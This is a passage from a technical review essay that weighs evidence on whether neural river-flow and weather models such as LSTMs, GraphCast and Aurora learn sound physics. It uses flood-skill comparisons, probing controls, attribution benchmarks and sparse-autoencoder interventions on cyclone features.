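| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −17% | 0.36 days |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −24% | 0.42 days |
| Sacramento | 0.63 | 0.66 | −31% | 0.72 days |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −20% | 0.62 days |

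All four models scored higher in the rare-flood years, but flow varies more in wet years, which tends to raise NSE, so the higher scores don't show that floods are easy to predict. The ranking is more informative. The LSTM came first on every measure in the table for those years, although it underestimated the highest flows by 17%. Its flattened response in large floods is therefore a problem, but the problem was worse in the Sacramento model.

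Frame and colleagues also grouped the flood peaks by rarity. The LSTM had the smallest average error in every group outside its training range except floods with return periods of 25–50 and 50–100 years, where the National Water Model did slightly better. That model's calibration, unlike the LSTM's training, had not excluded extreme floods, so the comparison was uneven.

Li and colleagues cite this study as evidence that deep learning models tend to degrade more than well-calibrated process-based models beyond their training record. Frame and colleagues found the opposite in their only like-for-like comparison, where the Sacramento model's errors grew faster than either network's. The closest support for Li and colleagues' reading is the National Water Model's small lead in those two groups.

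The experiment's medians mostly describe moderately rare floods, because 1,260 of the 1,620 catchment-years with floods above the five-year threshold were in the 5–25-year group and only 84 were beyond 100 years. The threshold also differed from river to river, while the networks trained on all the rivers together. A flow per unit area that is a record on a dry river may be routine on a wet one. The LSTM had probably trained on flows of that size from other rivers, whereas the Sacramento model, calibrated one catchment at a time, had not. This is an advantage of training on many rivers, but the experiment does not show how well the LSTM would predict a flood larger than any in the collection.

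### Disagreement among expert models

Ranking forecast skill above expert expectation is easier to defend when the expectation is uncertain. For example, Lees and colleagues used soil moisture from a land model as the target for their probes.

Global water models show how far experts can disagree. Eight of them, run on the same weather, differ greatly in groundwater recharge, the water that seeps down to replenish aquifers. In warm, dry regions, some produce almost none even where more than 1,000 mm of precipitation falls in a year, while others produce over 200 mm. In warm, wet regions, their upper limits on evaporation differ by up to about 400 mm a year. The models also differ in what controls recharge. In four of them, places with more precipitation usually have more recharge, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.95 depending on the climate region. In the other four, the correlations range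 from 0.35 to 0.85.

No single model differs from the rest everywhere, so researchers cannot resolve the disagreement by dropping one. If they trained a probe to read recharge from a network, the result could depend on which model supplied the target. The models agree more on direction, since in most of them wetter places have more recharge and runoff. This gives some support to response tests that require only the right direction, although a difference between places is not the same as a change over time in one place.

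HydroTuring's results also count against treating expert models as a safe reference. The 22 process-based models passed 302 of their 398 scored tests (76%), and the seven AI-based models passed 98 of 133 (74%). Some process-based models failed in basic ways. One model's simulated evaporation was 1.27 times its potential evapotranspiration input, and another's simulated leaves held 20.3 mm of water despite a capacity of 2 mm. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's class does not by itself predict whether it is physically consistent.

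However, the two percentages are weak evidence about networks without built-in physics, because six of the seven AI-based models have stores that experts designed. Those six passed 93 of 122 tests (76%), while the ordinary LSTM passed only 5 of 11. Some of the LSTM's tests were harder than average, but not by enough to explain the gap. It failed the drought test, the time-step test and the test with an added storm. About three in ten of the models scored on each of these tests failed it.

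The Sacramento model clearly shows the conflict between the two standards. Combined with a standard snow model, it passed every HydroTuring test on which it was scored. In Frame and colleagues' study, the same combination had a median NSE 0.15 lower than the LSTM's in the rare-flood years. It passed every test partly because Li and colleagues used it as one of the exact references when they validated the tests. Even so, anyone who chose between these two models by physics tests alone would often get the worse flood forecast.

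### Corrections that look like violations

Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that conservation laws might even harm a network's predictions, because measured rain and measured flow do not always balance. Suppose that 1,300 mm of rain falls on a mountain catchment in a year, but the gauges are in the valleys and record only 1,000 mm. If 200 mm evaporates, 1,100 mm reaches the river. A model that conserves the recorded rain cannot produce that much flow, but an ordinary LSTM can because it need not conserve water. Its forecast would be right even though it would appear to create at least 100 mm of water a year.

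Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested Beven's idea with two American weather datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, that disagree about long-term rainfall. Daymet tends to give higher totals in the wetter eastern catchments. They trained both kinds of LSTM and calibrated the Sacramento model on each dataset, with these median NSE scores:

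| Model | Daymet | NLDAS |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Sacramento | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The Sacramento model predicted far too much flow in the eastern half of the country when it used Daymet, and Frame and colleagues infer that Daymet overestimates the rain there. Yet both networks did better with Daymet than with NLDAS. Daymet apparently contains more information about river flow, and the networks could use it because they had learned to allow for its errors, which vary with place and time. The Sacramento model could not do this even when calibrated separately for every river.

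Enforcing conservation reduced skill by 0.01 with Daymet, which is within the margin of error, and not at all with NLDAS. Counts of catchments show a slightly clearer pattern. The ordinary LSTM had a higher Kling-Gupta efficiency than the mass-conserving one in 323 of 531 catchments with Daymet, but in only 249 with NLDAS. This would be expected if being free to break the water balance helps mainly when the rainfall data are biased.

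Daymet was also a fairly easy test of the constraint, because the trash cell can absorb surplus rain. A mass-conserving LSTM cannot add rain that the gauges missed, so a dataset with too little rain would probably reduce its forecast skill more.

Frame and colleagues conclude that strict conservation generally harms prediction but accounts for only a small part of the gap between the networks and the Sacramento model. Most of the gap must then come from that model's other equations. They also suggest that conservation laws may be a poor foundation for a theory of catchments, though they accept that real water is conserved. A difference of 0.01 seems too small to support such a large claim.

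A network that departs from textbook physics may be correcting errors in its data. HydroTuring's invented weather cannot reveal this, because its rainfall is exact by definition and any correction counts as an error. The flood-forecasting LSTM may be an example, since it predicted less runoff when snow fell as rain instead. Wind carries snow past a gauge more easily than rain, so records often understate snowfall, and a network trained on them could forecast better by treating a recorded millimetre of snow as more than a millimetre of water. Even if this explanation is right, it would not justify the LSTM's response to the tenfold storm.

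### A different form of physics in weather models

A network might also contain sound physics in a form that experts would not recognise. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) ask whether neural weather models solve physical equations other than the conventional ones. They report some measurements, but their hypothesis goes well beyond what they measured.

The inner product of a model's vectors at two points of its mesh indicates how similarly the model represents those two places. Craig and colleagues measured how similar the models are by checking whether they represent the same pairs of places as similar. This comparison works even if the models' vectors have different lengths and meanings. Craig and colleagues found evidence that models with different architectures represent the atmosphere in similar ways.

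In slides on the same work, Craig and colleagues give preliminary figures for a version of the measure that compares only each point's ten nearest neighbours. Scores between GraphCast and Aurora ranged from about 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes to about 0.8 in the tropics. Different versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95 with each other. For comparison, language models and vision models score between 0.06 and 0.22. Craig and colleagues also found that GraphCast and Aurora change large weather patterns in their early layers and smaller ones in later layers.

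The hypothesis starts from the fact that each layer adds an increment to the vector at every mesh point. With many thin layers, this approaches a differential equation:

$$\frac{dX_n}{ds} = v(X_1, \dots, X_N, s)$$

Here $X_n$ is the vector at mesh point $n$, and $s$ is the depth in the network, which plays the role of time. Craig and colleagues propose treating each $X_n$ as the position of a particle in a space with many dimensions. They suggest that the particles move towards the minimum of a learned "free energy", which in slightly tidied notation is

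$$F = \iint W(X,X')\,\rho(X)\,\rho(X')\,dX\,dX' + \int V(X)\,\rho(X)\,dX + \int \rho(X)\log\rho(X)\,dX$$

where $\rho$ describes how the particles are distributed. The first term represents interactions between pairs of particles, the second depends on where each particle is, and the third favours spreading them out. Movement of this kind slows as it nears the minimum, so the largest changes come first. Craig and colleagues link those to the largest weather patterns, which would explain the order they observed in the layers.

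That order is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a network might work from coarse to fine for many other reasons. Craig and colleagues also have not yet established how the free energy depends on the particles' coordinates. The similarity between models is better supported, but it doesn't show that they share an understanding of physics, because they learned from overlapping reconstructions of the same atmosphere and could have picked up the same errors.

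If the hypothesis is right, a researcher could search GraphCast for the terms of the conventional equations, find none, and wrongly conclude that it had learned no physics. A response test would avoid that mistake and can also expose a real fault, because a model that has learned a different but valid form of physics should still behave like the atmosphere. According to theory and detailed simulations, tiny disturbances grow very fast at small scales and then spread to larger ones, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Pangu-Weather, another neural weather model, greatly underestimates this growth. The expert expectation is well founded in this case, and accurate forecasts are no reason to abandon it.

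### What withheld data leave out

Critics reply that withheld data usually come from the same climate as the training data, so testing on them cannot reveal whether a network uses temperature as a substitute for sunshine. The global flood study also included harder tests on whole climate zones or continents withheld from training, but even those records come from the recent past. Nearing and colleagues themselves say they do not know whether models without explicit processes become unreliable when conditions change.

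Good scores can also leave the most important question unanswered. The LSTMs that Reichert and colleagues retrained scored well but disagreed on even the direction of the response to warming. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that neural weather models systematically underestimate record-breaking extremes, and tests this on ten models.

This also weakens an argument by Frame and colleagues against physical constraints. They point out that a constraint can only reduce the set of functions a network is able to learn, so it helps only if it leads training to a better function. But many functions may fit the record equally well and differ in a warmer climate, and a law that holds in both climates can rule some of them out. In the convection experiment by Beucler and others, the constraints improved accuracy only in the warmer climate, which is consistent with this.

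A learned correction can fail when the data source changes, even if the climate stays the same. An LSTM that has learned to discount Daymet's excess rain would probably discount NLDAS rain as well, and predict too little flow. *AIFL* (2026) trains a global river model on ERA5-Land, then fine-tunes it on data from the IFS, the European weather centre's forecasting system. Fine-tuning makes sense if part of what a network learns is specific to its data source.

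Climate projections are a harder case because their rainfall comes from climate models, which have their own errors, and nobody can fine-tune a network on river flows that have not happened yet. Nearing and colleagues also speculate about predicting floods directly from a weather model's wind, pressure and temperature, without a rainfall estimate or river model in between. That would avoid errors in the rainfall data but tie the network even more closely to one weather model.

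Researchers could test whether a departure from physics is a correction by training the same network on Daymet and on NLDAS, then running the same response test on both versions. A departure that appears with only one dataset probably reflects that dataset's errors. If it appears with both, it could reflect how the rivers actually behave, a shortcut that both versions learned, or an error common to both datasets, and hydrologists would need other evidence to tell these apart.

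## Does the model use the quantities found inside it?

A linear probe recovered soil moisture from a British river-flow LSTM with a median correlation of up to 0.90, but the LSTM's forecasts might still not depend on that signal. For example, a network with two memory cells could forecast river flow as $q = c_1 + c_2$, while a probe finds that $m = c_1 - c_2$ closely follows the soil moisture record. The forecast doesn't depend on $m$, because if $c_1$ rises by 1 and $c_2$ falls by 1, $m$ rises by 2 and $q$ stays the same.

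A probe can succeed on such a network for two reasons. The probe may be flexible enough to compute soil moisture itself from whatever weather information the network retains. Or soil moisture may correlate with something the network does use, such as a running total of rain.

### Readable but unnecessary

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created a case in which a network had no use for the quantity they probed. They trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave some of them only past-tense sentences, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. A probe of one such network could still tell past from present in other sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on as many mixed-tense examples. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

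Much of this information was already in the input. The networks started from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When the team used random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%. River and weather models have a similar problem, since past rain and temperature already contain a good deal of information about the soil. Ravichander and colleagues also built artificial tasks for which the property was pure noise, and the networks still encoded it well above chance.

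Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, found a similar gap in nine general-purpose forecasting models, which extend any series of numbers from its past values. They generated artificial series from known laws, such as a straight trend or an oscillation, and tested whether a linear probe could read the law's parameter (the slope of the trend, for example) from each model's hidden state. Separately, they gave each model two histories that differed only in that parameter and compared the change in its forecast with the correct change. A score of 1 means that the model's response matched that of an ideal forecaster that knows the law, and a negative score means that the forecast moved in the wrong direction.

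The probe came within 5% of the best achievable correlation in 42 of the 63 combinations of model and law, but the median response score across all 63 was only 0.46. Of those 42, 20 had a response score below 0.5 and five moved in the wrong direction. The probe could read the trend slope almost perfectly in eight of the nine models, but three of those eight responded to a change of slope in the wrong direction.

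Yang and colleagues traced the gap to how a new slope or frequency changed the hidden state. About 99.6% of that change (measured by its squared size) lay in directions with no first-order effect on the forecast, like raising $c_1$ and lowering $c_2$ by the same amount. But most directions have no such effect, because the forecast had only 16 steps and hidden states usually contain hundreds of numbers or more. The 99.6% figure is therefore weaker evidence than the weak and reversed forecasts.

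### Control tasks and shuffled data

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. They trained probes on the internal vectors of ELMo, a language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech labels each word has. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

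| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was much better than the linear one at memorising but barely better at the real task, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this one. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is only to memorise each word's label. That seems a fair objection to treating selectivity as a precise correction. It matters less if researchers use the control only to check whether a probe is too flexible.

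For rivers, a control task could give each catchment a random number in place of its average soil moisture. If a probe recovered those numbers from the cell state, it would be doing so by identifying the catchment. This would be a useful check on the small non-linear probe that recovered soil moisture levels in Britain. A similar check, with a random number for each point on the map, is even more important for the much larger decoders attached to Aurora.

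A shuffle control destroys the information that a finding should depend on, then checks whether the finding still appears. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, applied one to their model of how students learn. The model's equations describe how knowledge grows with practice and fades without it, with a separate forgetting rate for each topic. They fitted the model to the answers of 25,000 students on 39 topics. The fitted forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the topics' difficulty, which many researchers would have taken as evidence that the rates were meaningful.

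They then shuffled the order of each student's answers and refitted the model. Forgetting happens over time, so a correlation that reflected forgetting should have fallen sharply. In the run they tested, it fell only from 0.845 to 0.829. The model's predictions were also just as accurate when every topic had the same forgetting rate. In a much older model of learning, the parameter for careless slips correlated with difficulty almost as strongly, at 0.795.

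The model's equations explain why. Under steady practice, a student's knowledge of a topic settles at

$$k^* = \frac{a}{a + \Lambda},$$

where $a$ is the effect of practice and $\Lambda$ is the forgetting rate. A higher $\Lambda$ lowers $k^*$ and so produces more wrong answers, even if the data contain almost no information about forgetting. Calibration could therefore use $\Lambda$ to reproduce the share of wrong answers on each topic. Kostanian and Beklaryan had measured difficulty by that same share, so the correlation was close to inevitable.

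The control is informative only if shuffling can change the result, so they also simulated students with known forgetting rates and planned rest periods. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the fitted and true rates was 0.40 in the original order and 0.03 after shuffling. But they had to choose settings that made forgetting easy to see. With their first settings, the model could not recover the rates even from data in the original order.

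A forgetting rate is a named parameter in an expert's equation, so this case is closer to a drainage rate in a differentiable river model than to a probe. But a probe's correlation can mislead in the same way. To check, a hydrologist could pair each day's cell state with the soil moisture on the same date in another year, which would keep the season but remove the link to that year's weather. If the correlation stayed high, the original correlation was mostly due to the season. The 180-day shift in the British study changed both the season and the weather, so it could not separate their effects.

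### Attribution maps with a known answer

Attribution maps have a related problem, because experts usually have no correct map to compare them with. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, created a task for which they knew the correct map in advance. They generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, and calculated an invented climate variable from each map:

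$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Here $x_i$ is the departure from average temperature at point $i$, and each $C_i$ is a different piecewise linear function that passes through zero. The true contribution of point $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. A network trained on these maps explained 99% of the variance in $F$ on new maps, so it had learned a close approximation of $F$. Large errors in an attribution map would therefore come mostly from the attribution method.

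The simplest method maps the slope of the output with respect to each input. Its maps had an average correlation of about zero with the true contributions. A slope measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution even in sign. If $x_i$ is −2 and the output has a constant slope of 3 from −2 to zero, the input contributes −6 although the slope is positive. Integrated gradients and three other methods that account for the size of the input had average correlations of about 0.8. A common form of layerwise relevance propagation mixed up positive and negative contributions.

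The result gives some support to the earlier integrated-gradients finding about snow on the Clearwater River. But the benchmark is an easier case than a river because its inputs don't interact. In a catchment, the effect of today's rain depends on last week's, so there is no single correct way to divide the resulting flow between them.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested attribution on a system whose inputs interact and found that a good forecast does not guarantee an attribution map that agrees with the physics. They used the Lorenz equations, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple example of chaos, and derived the correct sensitivities and attributions directly from them. A neural network predicted the system almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999, but its sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the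 correct ones where its forecasts were best.

### Features for cyclones, atmospheric rivers and sea ice

Changing an internal quantity and watching the forecast is a more direct test of whether a model uses it. MacMillan and Ouellette did this with GraphCast, after using sparse autoencoders to find quantities worth changing. They concentrated on the eighth of its 16 layers, where each mesh point has a vector $v$ of 512 numbers. In their main autoencoder, an encoder gives each of the 4,096 features a score, a sparsity step (TopK) keeps the 32 largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and a decoder rebuilds $v$ from the features that remain:

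$$\alpha = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\alpha + b.$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and $b$ so that $\hat{v}$ comes as close as possible to $v$.

MacMillan and Ouellette looked for a cyclone feature by comparing every feature with three years of maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. The best match, feature 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 would mean that the feature identified every marked point and nothing else. The best single entry of $v$ scored only 0.01, so the autoencoder had isolated something that was hard to find in the individual entries. It helped less with atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that carry heavy rain to places such as the American west coast, because a single entry of $v$ already scored 0.30. No feature matched atmospheric blocking, in which a weather system stalls for days.

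Two other features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from the weather, though they note that they show only a correlation. This is not very strong evidence, because sunlight and air temperature near the poles also follow a yearly cycle. An autoencoder trained on a version of GraphCast with random weights also found features with a seasonal cycle. A more convincing test would check whether the Arctic feature departs from its usual level for the season in years with unusually little ice.

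Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, offer software for this kind of search. In one example, a combination of GraphCast's internal numbers closely follows humidity in the tropics. But humidity is one of GraphCast's inputs, and the team presents such matches only as hypotheses to test.

MacMillan and Ouellette tested the cyclone feature on Hurricane Ida in 2021. They ran a ten-day forecast starting when Ida began to intensify rapidly, and multiplied the feature's activity by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every six-hour step. Larger factors produced stronger winds and lower central pressure, and smaller factors produced a weaker storm. The storm kept roughly the same path and still died out over land, except that a factor of 1.5 made it grow to an unphysical strength.

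They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed the approximate balance of forces around the eye of a cyclone:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + f v_\theta$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v_\theta$ is the speed of the wind around it, $g$ is gravity and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The balance held for moderate changes to the feature, so wind and pressure changed together as they should. This is better evidence than a fall in pressure alone. However, MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the eight later layers might turn many kinds of disturbance back into something like a normal storm. The balance would then depend more on those layers than on the feature.

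### A useful feature without a physical meaning

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same autoencoder to test whether a feature must have a physical meaning to matter for the forecast. MacMillan and Ouellette had noticed features that seemed to follow GraphCast's mesh instead of the weather. To identify them, Gu and Last rotated the atmosphere around the globe by five angles. A feature that represents storms should move with the storms. Six features, which Gu and Last call grid-locked, stayed at the same mesh points under all five rotations.

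They removed one of the six features throughout 48-hour forecasts from six starting dates. The global error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, rose by 1.50 m, or 19%. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but wasn't grid-locked had almost no effect. Many of the other grid-locked features mattered less, and the size of the effect varied by weather variable.

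So GraphCast relies on at least one quantity that no meteorologist would have thought to probe for, and a search limited to known quantities would miss it. Gu and Last suggest that grid-locked features may help carry local information around the globe. In a first test, removing one of these features barely changed the effects of strengthening a vorticity feature.

Alternatively, a feature that is active at the same points in all weather may act mostly as a constant that the later layers have adapted to. Setting it to zero would then disrupt those layers even if it carried no information about the day's weather. Replacing the feature with its average value would be a fairer test, because it would remove only the variation.

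### Weakening and strengthening a storm

GraphCast tends to underestimate how quickly tropical cyclones intensify. Gu and Last therefore looked at two features that do have physical associations, one with convection (rising moist air) and one with low-level vorticity (the spin of the air near the surface). They had labelled features by checking which weather variables were unusually high or low where each feature was active. They ran 96-hour forecasts of seven rapidly intensifying storms and changed one feature at a time within 1,500 km of each storm's starting position:

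$$f' = f + (s - 1)\,\max(f - f_{\mathrm{normal}},\ 0)$$

Here $f$ is the feature's activity, $f_{\mathrm{normal}}$ is its usual activity at the same place and season without a storm, and $s$ is the strength of the change. Setting $s = 0$ returns the feature to $f_{\mathrm{normal}}$, and $s = 2$ doubles the excess caused by the storm.

Returning the convection feature to its quiet level reduced the storms' forecast deepening (the fall in central pressure as a storm intensifies) by a median of 2.5 hPa. Doing the same to the vorticity feature reduced it by a median of 3.0 hPa. When Gu and Last made this change to control features that are active about as often worldwide, the median effect was less than 0.1 hPa.

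The comparison with the control features shows that the forecast depends on features that are active in the storm, but not that it depends on convection in particular. Inside the storms, the control features were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so returning them to normal was a very small change. Gu and Last also ran a better control for this purpose, making changes of matching size in random directions, but only for a group of three convection features and not for vorticity.

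They then strengthened the two features to see whether the forecasts would improve. With the best value of $s$ for each storm, the median reduction in central pressure error was 51% with the convection feature and 42% with the vorticity feature. A forecaster could not have known those values in advance, so Gu and Last repeated the comparison using, for each storm, the value of $s$ that had worked best on the other six. They also tried a simple bias correction, which adds the average error from the other six storms to the forecast pressure. The table gives the errors in hPa.

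| Storm | Unmodified | Convection | Vorticity | Bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

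The gain from convection disappeared. Five of the seven forecasts still improved, one of them barely, but Haishen and Haiyan became so much worse that the median error rose from 6.40 to 7.43 hPa. Vorticity did much better, improving all seven forecasts, but its median error was still slightly higher than that of the bias correction, which needs no knowledge of the model's internals. Gu and Last reply that the bias correction changes only a reported number, whereas strengthening a feature changes the whole simulated storm. That is an advantage if the rest of the storm also becomes more accurate, but they scored only the central pressure.

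A separate test on five Southern Hemisphere storms gave more favorable results for convection. Gu and Last doubled the excess activity of three convection features in every storm, without tuning the strength individually. The error fell by 5% to 70% in four storms and rose by 9% in the fifth.

These errors are all measured against ERA5, whose grid is too coarse to capture the centre of an intense cyclone. For the seven storms in the table, ERA5's lowest pressures are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. A forecast that deepens a storm beyond ERA5 may therefore be closer to the real storm, even though it scores worse here. The experiment is good evidence that these features influence GraphCast's storms, but much weaker evidence about whether changing them would help a forecaster.

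### Heatwaves and fluid flows

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) found a heatwave feature in a smaller weather model called SONNY. The feature was most active over western Europe on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. When Cheon added the feature's direction to the model's internal state, the 24-hour forecast for Europe became up to 1.42 °C warmer on average, and the warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added.

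Cheon takes this proportional response as a sign that the feature encodes heatwave intensity, but a small enough change in almost any direction produces a roughly proportional response in a smooth network. Cheon also made the change at SONNY's last full-width block, where little of the network was left to process it. The study reports no comparison with other features or random directions, which would show whether this feature's response is unusual.

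The choice of autoencoder also affected the result. Cheon had replaced the standard encoder with a more flexible one. With a standard autoencoder, the best match for the same heatwave was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Someone using only the standard version might have concluded that SONNY has no feature for European heatwaves.

Results from a more general model are harder to interpret. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Walrus, a model that simulates many kinds of fluid and other continuous material. The autoencoder produced more than 20,000 features, too many to inspect by hand, so they ranked the features using enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling. They then compared simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds.

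Some groups of features played similar roles in several of the simulations, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond neatly to the components into which physicists usually divide such a flow. Walrus also made systematic errors, predicting structures that were too spread out or too concentrated, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald linked some of these errors to changes in which features were active. The difficulty of matching features to the physics is discouraging because shear flow is a deliberately simple and well-understood case. The features may represent the flow in a valid but unfamiliar way, as some researchers suspect of weather models, or the autoencoder may have divided up the model's activity badly.

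### What an intervention adds to a probe

An intervention can rule out the situation in the invented network, where soil moisture was readable but had no effect on the forecast. The result still depends on which cells the researcher changes and by how much. A researcher could raise the probe's soil moisture reading, $c_1 - c_2$, by 2 in several ways. Adding 1 to $c_1$ and subtracting 1 from $c_2$ would leave the forecast, $c_1 + c_2$, unchanged. Adding 2 to $c_1$ alone would raise the forecast by 2, and subtracting 2 from $c_2$ alone would lower it by 2. In an LSTM with 64 memory cells, there are far more ways to produce the same change in the reading.

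In all 63 of their cases, Yang and colleagues could calculate a change to the hidden state that produced almost exactly the correct forecast response. Yet these changes were almost unrelated in direction to the ones caused by altering the input series. The models could produce the right response, but the ordinary input often failed to trigger it. A successful steering experiment can therefore show what the later layers are able to do without showing what they do in a normal forecast.

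Removing a feature is less exposed to this problem because it takes away activity that the model itself produced. Its effects can still mislead, as a neuroscience example in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change disturbed other regions that depended on the silenced one, so a large effect does not prove that the removed part is itself needed. In neural networks, later components can partly compensate for a missing part, so a small effect does not prove that the part was unimportant.

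Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Gu and Last's convection feature could represent rising air, high humidity or just the presence of a tropical storm, and removing it might weaken the forecast storm in each case. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to derive a different prediction from each and test it. If the feature represents convection, for example, suppressing it should reduce the rainfall and the warming of the upper air near the storm's centre before the winds weaken. If it only marks the presence of a storm, there is no reason to expect that order. Gu and Last accept that their labels describe statistical associations and do not show that a feature represents the process it is named after.

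A network can use a correctly labeled internal signal and still get the physics wrong. For example, suppose a researcher found the signal for potential evapotranspiration in one of the river-flow networks that treated it as a driver of snowmelt. If the researcher strengthened that signal in spring, the forecast flow would probably rise. This would confirm that the network uses the signal, but the network would still be wrong about how evaporation affects a river.

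## Does agreement in the recorded climate hold in a different one?

Two models can contain the same correct quantity, use it in the same way on every recorded day and still give different forecasts for a warmer climate. An invented example shows how. Suppose that in one catchment's record, potential evapotranspiration (PET) is always 0.1 mm a day higher for every degree that the air is warmer than usual. If $p$ is the departure of PET from its usual value and $\tau$ is the departure of temperature, then $p = 0.1\tau$ on every recorded day. Two models calculate $L$, the extra water that evaporates:

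$$\text{Model A: } L = 0.8\,p \qquad\qquad \text{Model B: } L = 0.08\,\tau$$

Suppose A has the right rule. On a day 5 °C warmer than usual, $p$ is 0.5 mm, and both models predict an extra 0.4 mm of evaporation. They agree on every other recorded day too, so they forecast the same flow and get the same score. A probe recovers the loss $L$ equally well from both, because $L$ is the same series of numbers in each. An intervention doesn't distinguish them either, since raising $L$ inside either model lowers the forecast flow by the right amount.

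Now suppose the climate warms by 4 °C but PET rises by only 0.1 mm a day, because sunshine hasn't increased as it does between a cool day and a hot one. Model A adds 0.08 mm a day to the loss and model B adds 0.32 mm. Over a year the difference is 88 mm, more than a fifth of the flow of a river that carries 400 mm a year.

A and B are only two of the rules that fit. Any mixture $L = ap + b\tau$ gives the same answers on the recorded days as long as $0.1a + b = 0.08$. In the warmer climate its extra loss is $0.1a + 4b = 0.08 + 3b$, so it depends on $b$, which the recorded days don't determine.

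| $a$ | $b$ | Extra loss on a recorded day 5 °C warmer than usual | Extra loss in the warmer climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 mm | 0.08 mm |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.40 mm | 0.20 mm |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 mm | 0.32 mm |
| 1.2 | −0.04 | 0.40 mm | −0.04 mm |

The model in the bottom row simulates less evaporation when the climate warms, so it predicts that the river will rise. A longer record of the same kind would not reveal this error. A response test would reveal it only if the experimenter changed temperature and PET in a way that departed from their past relation, because all four models would respond identically if both rose in their usual proportion.

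Real records are less extreme than this. Across the catchments around the Great Lakes, Wi and Steinschneider found average correlations between daily temperature and PET of 0.94 or 0.83, depending on how they calculated PET. A correlation of 0.83 leaves about 31% of the variance in PET unexplained by temperature, so a network has some chance to learn which of the two matters. That chance may be smaller than this implies, because the soil averages evaporation over weeks before it affects the river, and temperature and PET move together much more closely over a season than from day to day.

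### California and the Great Lakes

Wi and Steinschneider first looked for this kind of error in 2022. They trained an LSTM on 15 catchments in California, then raised the temperature by up to 4 °C and left precipitation unchanged. This warming should lower annual flow where there are no glaciers, but the LSTM often predicted an increase, like the model in the bottom row of the table. An LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States made the same error less often. Adding a process-based model's output to the Californian LSTM's inputs also helped, but the improvement depended on which process-based model was used.

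That experiment checked only the direction of the response, so it would have missed model B, whose river falls in a warmer climate but falls too far. To judge the size of a response, a researcher needs some idea of the right size. Wi and Steinschneider found one in a disagreement between two standard ways of calculating PET. In slightly tidied notation, the Hamon and Priestley-Taylor methods are

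$$\mathrm{PET}_{H} = 1.2 \times 29.8\,D\,\frac{e_s(T)}{T+273.2}, \qquad \mathrm{PET}_{PT} = 1.1\,\frac{\Delta(T)}{\Delta(T)+\gamma}\,\frac{R_n}{\lambda}$$

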